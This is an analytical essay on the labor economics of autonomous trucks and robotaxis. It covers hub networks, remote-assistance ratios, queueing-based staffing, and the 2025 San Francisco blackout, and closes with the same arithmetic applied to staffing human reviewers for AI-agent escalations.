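Lee, Dalmeijer and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks*, extended the analysis to the whole country. They took 6,842 of Ryder's loads from four weeks of October 2019, again with empty returns, and the average distance was 242 miles. Their main network had 100 hubs and between 50 and 250 driverless trucks, and the software could still send any load directly with a human driver. Costs fell by 20% to 37%, depending on the number of trucks and the discount per mile.

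With 100 trucks and a 25% discount, the software assigned 4,828 loads to the hubs and left 2,014 with human drivers. Total costs fell by 25.2%. If human-driven trucks cost about $2 a mile, the saving is roughly $347 for each load that used the hubs. This leaves more money for yards and inspections than the saving in the earlier study, but Lee and colleagues don't count those costs either.

They did test the effect of slower hand-overs. As the time to load or unload a driverless truck rose from zero to two hours, savings fell by less than the number of loads using the hubs, because the software returned the least suitable loads to human drivers. The schedule can therefore absorb slow hand-overs, but they could still be expensive, since the model leaves out the cost of workers' time at the hub.

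The size of the network mattered more. When each state had its own trucks, which had to return there before taking another load, the saving fell to between 13% and 21%. Planning one week at a time worked almost as well as planning all four weeks at once, but with only a day's notice the trucks were often in the wrong place and carried fewer loads. A company that runs a dozen trucks on one or two routes, as Bot Auto does, can't expect the same reduction in empty miles.

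Uber Freight's *Our new report examines the future of autonomous trucking* uses historical prices to estimate that hubs are feasible on 80% of lanes (pairs of origin and destination) if the middle mile costs $1 a mile, and on 40% if it costs $2. Hubs are more feasible on longer hauls because the local legs are a smaller part of the total cost.

Uber Freight's figure for the middle mile includes the cost of running the hubs, so a truck that costs $1.89 a mile leaves only 11 cents a mile for them under the $2 threshold. For both hubs together, that is $25 on a 230-mile trip and $110 on a 1,000-mile trip. Bot Auto's cost fits the 40% estimate only if hauls are long or hubs are very cheap. In one of its charts, Uber Freight also assumes that local hauls become $76 cheaper because drivers swap trailers instead of waiting for loading and unloading. That saving requires customers to have spare trailers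 and room to park them.

All of these studies are models made before regular driverless long-haul service began in the United States. Most also involve a company with something to gain. Ryder funded the first Georgia Tech study with a gift and partly funded the second. Around the time it publicized the first, it also invested in Gatik, a developer of driverless trucks. Uber Freight had partnerships with Waymo and Aurora and hoped to arrange loads for driverless trucks. These interests may help explain why the Ryder studies concentrate on the orders that would benefit most from hubs, but they don't invalidate the calculations.

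An academic analysis of 2017 federal shipment data measured drivers' hours instead of costs. It covered hauls of more than 150 miles and included the rest required on longer trips. If driverless trucks could use highways nationwide in all weather, they could take over up to 94% of drivers' hours. If they operated only in the southern states where companies were testing them, the share would be about 10%. These results were also modeled before driverless service began, but they support the idea that little human work remains once driverless trucks take over the highway miles.

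It also gives a reason to expect local driving to be expensive. Long-haul drivers are commonly paid by the mile and not for time spent waiting. Short trips involve more waiting per mile, so the same rate would pay less per hour, and most of the few drivers interviewed disliked the prospect. Employers may have to pay more per mile for local work. Uber Freight argues that hubs would let drivers work closer to home, so some might accept less.

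### Ways round the hub

Sending the driverless truck all the way to the customer's yard eliminates the detour, the trailer swaps at the hubs and both local drivers. Deloitte's *Autonomous trucks lead the way* found no industry consensus on whether hubs would be needed in the long term. Direct delivery, however, requires the developer to prepare its system for city streets and for each customer's site. It also means that a tractor that costs at least 60% more than an ordinary one spends part of its day in local traffic, and perhaps at a loading dock. The operator can avoid the wait at the dock if the customer lets the truck drop one trailer and leave with another.

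Waabi, a Canadian developer, has chosen this approach. Waabi (2025) announced that its system could drive on both highways and surface streets and that the company would deliver directly to customers. Lior Ron, now Waabi's chief operating officer, argues for door-to-door driving in FreightWaves' *Beyond the highway*. He founded Uber Freight and led it when it published its case for hubs. In October 2026, Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Volvo trucks with Waabi's system had begun hauling freight directly to third-party facilities in Texas.

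Hubs and terminals remain common in 2026. Bot Auto runs between truck parks, and Aurora's service for McLane follows the hub model. Volvo makes direct deliveries with Waabi and, on the Oklahoma City route, with Aurora. It also hauls freight for the logistics company DSV between Aurora's terminals in Dallas and Houston, as FreightWaves' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions, DSV launch autonomous freight operations in Texas* describes. Another Volvo service between the two cities began in July with a safety driver on board, according to NAM's *Volvo Autonomous Solutions Starts Autonomous Route in Texas* (2026). Volvo plans to run driverless on some US highways by the first quarter of 2027.

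The operator can also have someone drive the local miles remotely. Starsky Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, built its business around this idea in the late 2010s. Its trucks were to drive themselves on the highway, while people in an office drove them between the highway and the depot. In 2019 it ran a truck on a public highway in Florida with nobody on board. It closed in 2020 after failing to raise more money. Because it never ran unoccupied trucks in regular service, its failure is little evidence of whether remote driving would have been cheaper than a hub.

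Kodiak, another US developer, uses a narrower version of the same idea. Kodiak (2025) announced that people with commercial driving licenses could steer its trucks remotely at low speed from a station with a wheel and pedals. These remote drivers help long-haul trucks enter and leave customers' sites and deal with situations such as a police officer's hand signals. The trucks drive themselves for most of the journey, so the remote drivers can move from one truck to another.

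Sharing remote drivers among trucks can make remote driving much cheaper than a hub. Suppose each end of a trip needs 15 minutes of remote driving, and the driver costs $47 an hour and is busy half the time. The human cost is then $47 a load. At a saving of 44.6 cents a mile, the operator recovers that in about 105 miles. If the driver stayed with one truck for the whole 230-mile trip, which took Bot Auto's truck about 3 hours and 40 minutes, the human cost would be about $173, more than the $103 saved.

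## Reading a remote-assistance ratio

Remote driving is cheap when one driver can serve several trucks in turn. Robotaxi companies share each remote assistant among even more vehicles. The usual measure is the remote-assistance ratio, the number of vehicles per assistant. To calculate a cost from this ratio, we need to know which vehicles and assistants it counts, how far the vehicles travel, and what an hour of an assistant's time costs.

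### From staffing to cost per mile

Waymo published most of the necessary figures in February 2026. With about 70 assistants on duty, its 3,000 vehicles drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 posts filled for the 168 hours in a week takes 11,760 assistant-hours, so each assistant-hour supported about 340 miles and 34 rides. The cost follows directly:

**assistance cost per mile = cost of an assistant-hour ÷ miles driven per assistant-hour**

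At an assumed $30 an hour, remote assistance costs about 9 cents a mile, or 88 cents a ride. A driver at the same hourly rate, averaging an assumed 17 mph, costs about $1.76 a mile, or 20 times as much. The driver would cost $2.50 a mile at 12 mph and $1.20 at 25 mph, but assistance would still cost about 9 cents.

The same staffing figures produce very different ratios depending on which vehicles and workers are counted. At 17 mph, 4 million miles a week means about 1,400 of the 3,000 vehicles are moving at any given time, on average. Waymo needs about 294 full-time employees to fill 70 posts around the clock, because each employee works about 40 of the week's 168 hours.

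| Waymo, February 2026 | Vehicles per assistant |
|---|---|
| Vehicles owned, assistants on duty | 43 |
| Vehicles moving, assistants on duty | 20 |
| Vehicles owned, assistants employed | 10 |
| Vehicles moving, assistants employed | 5 |

All of these ratios describe the same staff and the same wage bill. The best one to compare with drivers is 20 moving vehicles per assistant on duty, because a driver on duty handles one moving vehicle. The ratio of 43 includes cars that are charging or parked at a depot. Some stationary cars need an assistant, for example for a cabin check, so the number of vehicles that might need help from each assistant at a given moment is probably between 20 and 43.

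The estimate of 294 employees is a minimum. It fits the sample shifts in Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, which divide the day into three, but it doesn't account for holidays, sickness or the retraining that assistants undergo every six months. If people miss a tenth of their shifts, Waymo needs about 327 employees. The sample shifts last nine hours and overlap by one hour. If Waymo pays for all nine hours, assistance costs about 10 cents a mile.

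The cost of remote assistance per ride depends on how far the cars drive without passengers. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's mileage in California rose by 18% between the second and third quarters of 2026 while its rides fell by 3%. By the third quarter, 47.9% of the miles had no rider aboard. The distance driven per ride rose from about 6.7 miles to 8.2, so at 9 cents a mile, the cost of assistance per ride rose from about 59 cents to 72. The number of vehicles per assistant does not show this increase.

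### What overseas staff save

An average of $30 an hour may be too high for Waymo, because about half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where outside contractors employ them under Waymo's supervision. If those assistants cost $10 an hour (another invented figure) and work half of the hours, the average falls to $20 and assistance costs about 6 cents a mile. Waymo would save about $6 million a year by using them. A rule requiring all assistance to be done in the United States would add 3 cents a mile, too little to change the comparison with a driver much.

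The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that Waymo was the only one of seven companies with assistants overseas, and objected to the practice on safety and security grounds. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a vehicle and an assistant abroad, and 150 if the assistant is in the United States. Over a round trip, the difference adds about a fifth of a second to an exchange that takes several seconds, during which the vehicle continues to drive itself. The delay would be much more serious for remote driving, since research cited by Markey's office suggests that 300 milliseconds can be enough to make it dangerous. A company can therefore use cheaper staff on another continent more easily to advise vehicles than to drive them.

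Waymo's team that deals with collisions, the police and towing works only in the United States. Its assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licenses. Waymo trains them in local US road rules, but Markey's office considers this training a poor substitute for a US license. The office asked whether the assistant whose wrong answer led a Waymo car past a stopped school bus had a US license. The published figures don't show whether overseas assistants make more mistakes. If they do, the cost of those mistakes should count against the savings in wages.

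### How Cruise's figures fit together

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, gave figures on its remote assistance in November 2023. It had just grounded its driverless cars after a collision that injured a pedestrian. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, a session took place every four to five miles, sessions occupied 2% to 4% of the cars' time on the road, and there was roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles. These figures seem hard to reconcile with an earlier New York Times report that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle.

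Remote assistance can be frequent and still take little time. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, a car that gets help every four or five miles has a session every 16 to 20 minutes. If assistance takes up 2% to 4% of that time, each session lasts 19 to 48 seconds. An assistant responsible for 15 to 20 such cars would handle 45 to 75 sessions an hour and be busy 30% to 80% of the time. The workload may have been lighter, since Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that many sessions ended before a person looked at the problem.

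According to Vogt's comments in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, Cruise employed more assistants than its small fleet needed on average so that it could handle sudden bursts of requests. The assistants therefore had time to spare. Cruise answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, which is possible only if someone is nearly always free.

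The figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle is so much higher partly because it includes all staff, whether or not they are on duty, whereas the assistance ratio includes only the assistants on duty. Vogt believed that it also included the people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. If 100 Cruise vehicles were on the road day and night, they would need five to seven assistants at any moment, or 21 to 28 full-time employees to cover the week. At least 120 of the 150 operations workers would therefore do other work, and more would if some of the cars were parked at night.

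Counting only vehicles on the road, as Cruise did, Waymo had about 20 vehicles per assistant in 2026, little better than Cruise's 15 to 20 in 2023. Waymo's figure of 43 also includes vehicles that were not on the road. Waymo's cars may still need less help than Cruise's did, because Waymo's 70 assistants include the team that handles collisions, and they may spend more of their time waiting.

### The staff outside the ratio

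Waymo told Markey that assistants are a relatively small part of the staff behind its fleet. In each city, it also relies on mechanics, electricians, security guards, facilities managers, drivers who test the technology, and people who prepare the cars for passengers. A filing by Waymo (2026) to California's utilities regulator also describes rider support staff, who contact passengers when a trip is interrupted. The company also has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists available for the most serious incidents.

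Roadside crews are the part of this workforce most closely connected to remote assistance, because they handle the cases that nobody can resolve from a distance. Motional may send field staff to a stopped vehicle, and Waymo had to retrieve some cars by hand during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. A remote assistant may spend a minute on such a case, while the crew spends an hour traveling to the car and moving it.

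Depot work is more routine. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker who said human feces wasn't the worst thing they had found on a back seat. An ordinary taxi driver does much of this work, and also refuels the car and notices when a passenger leaves something behind. Removing the driver therefore moves some of these duties to people who aren't counted in a remote-assistance ratio.

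These jobs can cost far more than remote assistance. Waymo's vehicles drove an average of about 1,330 miles a week in February. At that mileage, one full-time worker per vehicle, at $30 an hour, costs 90 cents a mile. Waymo has about one remote-assistance employee for every ten vehicles, which comes to 9 cents a mile. If Waymo had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, as Cruise reportedly did, they would cost $1.35 a mile, more than three quarters of what the driver costs. Waymo hasn't published its number of operations workers per vehicle. Vogt expected that number to fall significantly as fleets grew, so Cruise's experience with a few hundred cars may not show what a fleet of thousands would need.

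The driver's $1.76 doesn't include mechanics or depots either. A fair comparison would add what a human-driven fleet spends on these, and count against the robotaxi only the extra work it creates.

### Could oversight keep robotaxis more expensive than private cars?

Before driverless taxis were common, Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez, then at MIT, argued that the cost of oversight could prevent them from competing with private cars. *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis* (Niedermeyer, 2019) reports that their working paper put the cost of owning and running a car in San Francisco at 72 cents a mile and that of a robotaxi at $1.58 to $6.01. Remote oversight, at $211,662 a year, was among the largest expenses, along with taxi licenses and insurance. Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019) describes a stronger version of the argument in the Harvard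 Business Review, which held that robotaxis could match the cost of older cars only if their remote operators earned well below the minimum wage.

Keeping one person on duty day and night for a year would cost $211,662, or about $24 an hour. At Waymo's average mileage, that adds about $3.05 to the cost of each mile if every car has its own overseer, 31 cents if ten cars share one, and 7 cents if 43 cars do.

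The conclusion about the minimum wage also depends on how many cars each person oversees. Suppose an operator can spend only 5 cents a mile on oversight. Someone who oversees one car moving at 17 mph could then earn at most 85 cents an hour, but someone who oversees 20 such cars could earn $17. R Street's *Road safety, health inequity and the imminence of autonomous vehicles* argues that consumers are unlikely to save much from robotaxis because regulation requires human oversight of safety-critical systems. That would follow if the rules required a person for every vehicle or every few vehicles, but not if one person could oversee 20.

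At Waymo's staffing levels, remote assistants alone don't make robotaxis more expensive than private cars. But they use a noticeable share of the budget because, unlike private cars, robotaxis drive many miles empty. If only 52% of a robotaxi's miles carry a rider, as in California in the third quarter, the whole service has to cost less than about 38 cents per mile driven to match a private car at 72 cents per occupied mile. Remote assistance accounts for 9 of those 38 cents.

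The rest of the workforce is a bigger obstacle. About four workers for every ten vehicles, at $30 an hour, would use up the 38 cents, leaving nothing for the car, electricity or insurance. Labor costs could therefore keep robotaxis more expensive than private cars even if oversight were free. This comparison somewhat overstates the robotaxis' disadvantage, since it sets a 2019 estimate for private cars against an assumed wage for today.

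The published version of the study, *Autonomous taxis & public health* (Nunes and Hernandez, 2020), puts less emphasis on oversight and attributes the problem partly to low use of the vehicles and unrealistic profit expectations. Nunes and Hernandez calculate that a robotaxi with one paying party at a time would match a private car only if its capacity use rose from 52% to 100% and its profit fell from 27 cents a mile to 17. Waymo's empty miles suggest that this explanation has held up better than the one about oversight.

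They also conclude that the comparison must include the value of the time people spend driving. The 72 cents pays for a car but not for its owner's time at the wheel. If the owner values that time at $10 an hour, it adds 59 cents a mile at 17 mph. Someone who can work or rest in the back of a robotaxi may reasonably pay more for it than a private car costs.

### What the missing request rate would tell us

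We can work out the cost of assistance without knowing how often cars request help, but we need that rate to work out whether the cost will fall. All seven companies that Markey approached withheld the request rate, and none disclosed what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's plan.

Aurora answered only that the frequency varies. May Mobility, another of the seven, objected that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so a comparison could mislead. Waymo keeps detailed records by city and time of day. It wrote that software improvements had materially reduced the number of requests per mile, but it treated the numbers as trade secrets. It also listed its ratios of operators to vehicles as confidential, though the same letter gave the size of its fleet and the number of assistants on duty.

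Waymo's other objection has some merit. Its cars may request advice even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve most requests before anyone answers, so a raw count would exaggerate how much they depend on people. Waymo, which already measures its assistants' handling time, could instead publish the number of requests that people answer and the average time each takes.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026. If the number of other requests per mile stayed the same, total requests per mile fell by almost 90%. If other requests became more common, the total may have fallen much less or even risen. These percentages alone therefore don't show how much human time a mile requires.

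The following calculation shows what is missing, using Waymo's 340 miles per assistant-hour and assuming that each answered request occupies a person for 30 seconds.

| Miles between answered requests (invented) | Requests per assistant-hour | Time busy | Assistance cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 | 57% | 9 cents |
| 20 | 17 | 14% | 9 cents |
| 100 | 3.4 | 3% | 9 cents |

The wage bill is the same in every row, but how much the fleet could grow with the same staff varies widely. If requests come every five miles, the assistants are already fairly busy, so the fleet can't grow much without more assistants or fewer requests per mile. If requests come every 100 miles, most of the wages pay for assistants to be available, and the same staff might be able to support a much larger fleet.

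For the same reason, an outsider can't tell whether a rising ratio means that the software has improved or that the assistants have less time to rest. No one can use the ratios to rank companies by how well their cars drive either, because a company with poor software and hard-pressed assistants could report the same ratio as one with excellent software and plenty of spare staff.

Tesla's practice makes the ratio even harder to interpret, because its remote assistants occasionally drive a car that has stopped or nearly stopped. At their limit of 10 mph, an assistant takes a minute and a half to move the car a quarter of a mile, several times as long as a brief confirmation takes. A useful disclosure would count these cases separately.

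California provides a partial substitute for the missing rate. The state's utilities regulator, the CPUC, already collected data on collisions and citations, and in 2024 it introduced reporting of cars that stopped when they should have been moving. Hubbard reports that Waymo recorded 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. That is about one every 200 miles, which looks far better than Cruise's one session every four or five miles.

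But the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. The regulator defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle can't proceed without outside help. If Hubbard's count uses this definition, it leaves out the few-second exchanges that make up much of an assistant's work. It may also include some cars that needed no help. Waymo has pointed out that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the help was necessary.

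If the California figure applied to Waymo's whole fleet, each assistant would handle about 1.7 long stops an hour. Assuming three minutes per stop, which is an invented figure, these would take about five minutes of each hour. Assistants would spend the other 55 on shorter requests, other duties or waiting, but we can't tell how much time goes to each without the request rate.

The rate of long stops per mile was the same in the second and third quarters, so the number of long stops rose with mileage, even though Waymo gave fewer rides. This is consistent with Waymo's statement that requests per mile have fallen over time, since two quarters is a short period and only short requests may have declined.

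Waymo's costs will depend heavily on how these numbers change as its fleet grows. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). The latest public count of assistants is from February, so dividing October's fleet by it would give a meaningless ratio of 57. At February's ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 assistants on duty, which would take almost 2,000 employees and cost roughly $120 million a year. Waymo may need far fewer people than that if its present staff spend most of their time waiting.

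## Staffing for peaks and for failures that come together

Remote assistants who spend much of their time waiting may still be needed. Requests arrive irregularly, so a company that staffs only for the average will often have more requests than people. How many extra people it needs depends on the size of the fleet and on whether its vehicles tend to need help at the same time.

### From average load to a number of people

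The calculation starts from the offered load, the average number of people that the requests would keep busy:

**offered load = requests per hour × hours per request**

Suppose each vehicle needs help for 3% of its driving time, the middle of the range that Cruise gave in 2023. Two hundred vehicles on the road might then send 720 requests an hour, each lasting 30 seconds, which is enough work to keep six assistants constantly busy. Six could keep up only if each request arrived just as another ended. In practice, requests sometimes bunch together, and six assistants would have no spare time to clear the backlog.

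Call centers plan for this with a queueing model called Erlang C. It imagines a single line of requests, each of which goes to the next free person. From the load and the number of staff, it calculates the waiting probability, which is the chance that a new request finds everyone busy. A simple rule gives nearly the same answer as the full model:

***N* = *a* + *β*√*a***

Here *N* is the number of assistants on duty, *a* is the load and *β* (beta) is the safety margin. The rule uses a square root because, when requests are independent, the number in progress varies around *a* with a standard deviation of about √*a*. Setting *β* = 2 therefore covers peaks up to two standard deviations above the average. The table uses *β* = 2, and its costs assume $30 an hour and 17 mph, as before.

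| Moving vehicles | Load | Assistants on duty | Vehicles each | Time busy | Requests that wait | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 3 | 7 | 20% | 2.5% | 26 cents |
| 200 | 6 | 11 | 18 | 55% | 4.9% | 10 cents |
| 2,000 | 60 | 76 | 26 | 79% | 3.0% | 7 cents |

The software is equally good in all three fleets, but assistance costs about four times as much per mile in the smallest fleet as in the largest. A pilot project with 20 vehicles will therefore make human fallback look more expensive than it would be at scale.

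The gain from scale levels off, however. If each vehicle needs help 3% of the time, an assistant can serve at most 33 vehicles on average in a fleet of any size. Growing from 2,000 vehicles to 20,000 raises the number per assistant only from 26 to 31. Halving the help each vehicle needs would raise it to 49 in the 2,000-vehicle fleet. If Waymo chose its 70 assistants by this rule, it would need about 406 on duty to expand from 3,000 vehicles to 20,000, compared with 470 at a constant ratio.

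A smaller margin saves money but makes more vehicles wait. With *β* = 1, the largest fleet needs 68 assistants instead of 76, but 23% of requests wait instead of 3%.

The rule assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any free assistant can take any request, and that nobody gives up waiting. The load should be measured in the busiest hour, since staffing for the daily average would leave too few people for the evening rush. The time per request should include the time an assistant needs to understand the situation.

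### How many vehicles one person can handle

Robotics researchers have a name for the limit of 33 vehicles. They call it fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate at once. In simplified form, the definition that Olsen and Goodrich proposed in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* is

**fan-out = (time unattended + time with the person) ÷ time with the person**

A vehicle that drives for 970 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help has a fan-out of 33. The formula assumes that no two vehicles need help at the same time, so 33 is an upper limit on the number of vehicles per operator rather than a staffing level.

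Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots. Eight people raced for prizes to find ten targets in a maze, with 18 robots available to each. With simple robots that stopped at every obstacle, each player kept an average of 1.5 robots active. With robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles, the average was 5.1, and it rose to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. A display that forced players to scroll cut the average for the path-planning robots from 5.1 to 4.0.

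The experiment also showed a weakness of fan-out as a measure of progress. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simple robots, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, because the robots reached the next obstacle sooner. A company could likewise raise its number of vehicles per assistant by driving them more slowly, without reducing the help they need per mile.

A person who watches vehicles continuously can handle far fewer than one who waits for requests. Moran (2025), in *Coventry University studies safe oversight of self-driving services*, reported that one person could safely monitor up to five vehicles in the university's experiment with experienced drivers. If that person costs $30 an hour and each vehicle travels at 17 mph, monitoring five vehicles costs 35 cents per vehicle-mile, however rarely they need help.

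Two studies have estimated the staff needed for remote support on a much larger scale. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, proposed a national system modeled on air traffic control. They assumed that driverless vehicles account for 10% of traffic and need ten minutes of help every 11,000 miles. They also required enough staff that no more than one request in 1,000 would find every remote driver busy. By their estimate, the New York area needs 103 remote drivers at peak times and Buffalo needs 13. People in the New York area drive 17 times as many miles as people in Buffalo, so each remote driver there covers more than twice as many miles.

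Hampshire and colleagues point out that separate centers for each company would need more staff than one shared center. By the square-root rule, ten companies that each have 200 moving vehicles need 110 assistants in total, while one center for all 2,000 vehicles needs 76. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found a similar effect in remotely driven freight vehicles, where the best ratio of operators to vehicles depended on fleet size, operating hours and how long a vehicle may wait.

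Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, used Erlang C to estimate the staff needed to support all driving in the United States. If each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, 19,072 employees working in shifts would be enough. Cutting the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten million added only 6.3% to the staff. The increase is small because, by the square-root rule, a peak load of about 5,300 has a standard deviation of about 73, so each extra standard deviation of safety adds little more than 1% to the number on duty.

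Both studies took their request rates from California's 2018 records of disengagements, which occur when a test vehicle's software or safety driver ends automated driving. Disengagements are much rarer than requests for advice. Waymo's cars in California make a long stop with remote assistance about every 200 miles, more than 50 times as often as Hampshire and colleagues assumed. The studies are therefore better evidence of how staffing changes with scale than of how many people a real fleet needs.

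### Requests that arrive together

The rule's weakest assumption is that requests are independent. In an example from Hampshire and colleagues, the first vehicle to reach a fallen tree requests help, and the vehicles behind it soon do the same. To allow for such clusters, they replace √*a* in the rule with the standard deviation of a more variable stream of requests. If the variance is four times as large, the safety margin doubles. The doubled margin raises their estimate for the San Francisco area from 40 remote drivers to 51, and it would raise the staff for the fleet of 2,000 from 76 to 91.

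That adjustment is enough for a fallen tree but not for an event that affects a whole city. Goodall tested an emergency that put an extra million vehicles on the road during the busiest hour of the night shift. 57% of requests had to wait, but only for eight seconds on average. But the test assumed that each vehicle still needed help at its usual rate. In a later paper, *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) considered what would happen if every vehicle on the road in Boston needed a remote driver at once. There would be 147,000 requests, more than seven for each of the 19,072 operators in the country, most of whom would be off duty.

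Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2025), in *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, proved that when requests arrive in large batches, the number of spare staff must grow in direct proportion to batch size, which makes a square-root margin far too small. They also showed that requests can wait even when staff are idle much of the time, so low utilization doesn't prove that a company has too many people.

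Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 vehicles each need 30 seconds of help at the same moment. On average, 16 of the 76 assistants are free, and they would need more than 12 minutes to clear the batch. To clear it in one minute, the company would need 200 free assistants, or 260 on duty. Keeping the extra 184 on duty all year would cost about $48 million, or 16 cents a mile, more than twice what the company pays for assistance on ordinary days.

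### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had hundreds of robotaxis there, and Fortune reported that some stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of the intersection. One resident saw five crowding a single intersection.

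Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains how this happened. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, many cars met dark signals within a short period, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

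Waymo suspended the service that evening. It directed its cars to pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in waves, and resumed service on Sunday afternoon. It then began updating the software to give cars information about regional outages and make them cross dark intersections more decisively.

Waymo did not say how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited, but it did say that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second check, the checks would have taken only about 58 hours of work. The roughly 70 assistants on duty two months later could do that in 50 minutes if they had nothing else to do. The total work was therefore probably not the problem. Either the requests came within a very short time, or each took much longer than usual.

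Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless connections, or the software might have rejected the advice it received. Smith also suspected that companies manage their queues poorly. When robotaxis block one another, an assistant may have to free a particular car first, and a system that treats every car separately may not detect this.

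Suppose that during a blackout the 2,000 vehicles each need 30 seconds of help after every five minutes of driving instead of every 16. Fan-out falls from 33 to 11, so the 76 assistants can keep only 836 vehicles in service. The other 1,164 stand still, and each request waits almost eight minutes for an assistant. If the jam makes each request take a minute to handle, fan-out falls to six and more than 1,500 vehicles are waiting.

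Philip Koopman told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had trouble. He added that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

### What the remedies cost

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Whether standby staff are worth their wages depends on how often they are needed. Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010), in *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty*, found that the square-root rule fails when the main uncertainty is about the request rate. Weighing the cost of an extra person against the cost of being one person short works better in that case.

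An extra assistant on duty all year at $30 an hour costs $262,800. If the company needs the assistant only during one 12-hour blackout a year, that is $21,900 for each hour of need. Each extra assistant in the blackout example keeps 11 more vehicles in service, so the expense makes sense only if freeing a vehicle for an hour is worth at least about $2,000. A stopped vehicle loses the company only about $34 an hour in fares, assuming a $20 fare and February's average of 1.7 rides an hour per moving Waymo car. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine could easily do more than $2,000 of damage, but much of that cost would fall on other people.

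Standby staff are much cheaper if they can do other work in the meantime. A company could train 100 employees from other departments as reserve assistants. If each practiced two days a year, the training would cost $48,000 in wages, compared with $26 million for 100 people who only waited. The reserves would have to start within minutes, which may be difficult on a Saturday night.

Waymo's solution was to have its cars request help less often, which reduces the load during a blackout without adding staff. This takes engineering work and risks a car making a mistake that an assistant would have prevented. On an ordinary day, a 30-second check costs 25 cents. If a collision would cost $100,000, the check pays for itself if it prevents one collision in 400,000 crossings. During the blackout in the example, each extra check also delays the 1,164 waiting vehicles by 0.4 seconds apiece, or almost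 eight minutes in total. The threshold for requesting help should therefore depend on the length of the queue.

An update for power cuts doesn't cover every event that affects many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations that year. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California to set standards for robotaxis at major events and in emergencies.

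A car that pulls over to wait causes much less harm than one that stops in a traffic lane. Smith has long argued that the engineering definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard for where a vehicle may stop. Under a stricter definition, a car that paused in a traffic lane while it waited for advice might not count as fully driverless.

Such a stop is the only one of these remedies that still works if the wireless network fails. It requires software that can find a place to park without help, and there may not be enough curb space for hundreds of cars. If Waymo had 500 cars carrying passengers in the city, suspending them three hours earlier would also have cost it roughly $51,000 in fares, about a fifth of the annual cost of one assistant's post.

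A company that does none of this leaves much of the cost to others. Smith writes that first responders in San Francisco and Austin effectively subsidize automated vehicles. Koopman and Cummings want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size. Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis out of emergency crews' way.

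### One fault, many escalations

The same arithmetic applies to a team that handles escalations from AI agents, which are cases the agents pass to a person. If 200 agents each need a reviewer 3% of the time, there is enough work to keep six reviewers constantly busy, and the square-root rule gives a team of 11. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, applies Erlang C to these escalations. It compares the expected wait for a reviewer with the time in which someone could still undo the action. If the wait is longer, the company must add reviewers, escalate fewer cases, forbid that kind of action, or have the system refuse it by default.

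Escalations from agents aren't independent either. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a software team whose unresolved escalations carry over from one period to the next. Agents escalate more often as the code accumulates technical debt, the shortcuts that make later changes harder. But the model draws the number of new escalations in each period at random around an average, so it doesn't cover a single fault that stops every agent.

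Suppose a shared password expires and all 200 agents ask for help at once. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each case, the batch takes ten hours of work. With five reviewers free, the average number, clearing it takes two hours, and ordinary cases wait longer. But if the software groups the requests by cause, one person can renew the password and let all the agents continue.

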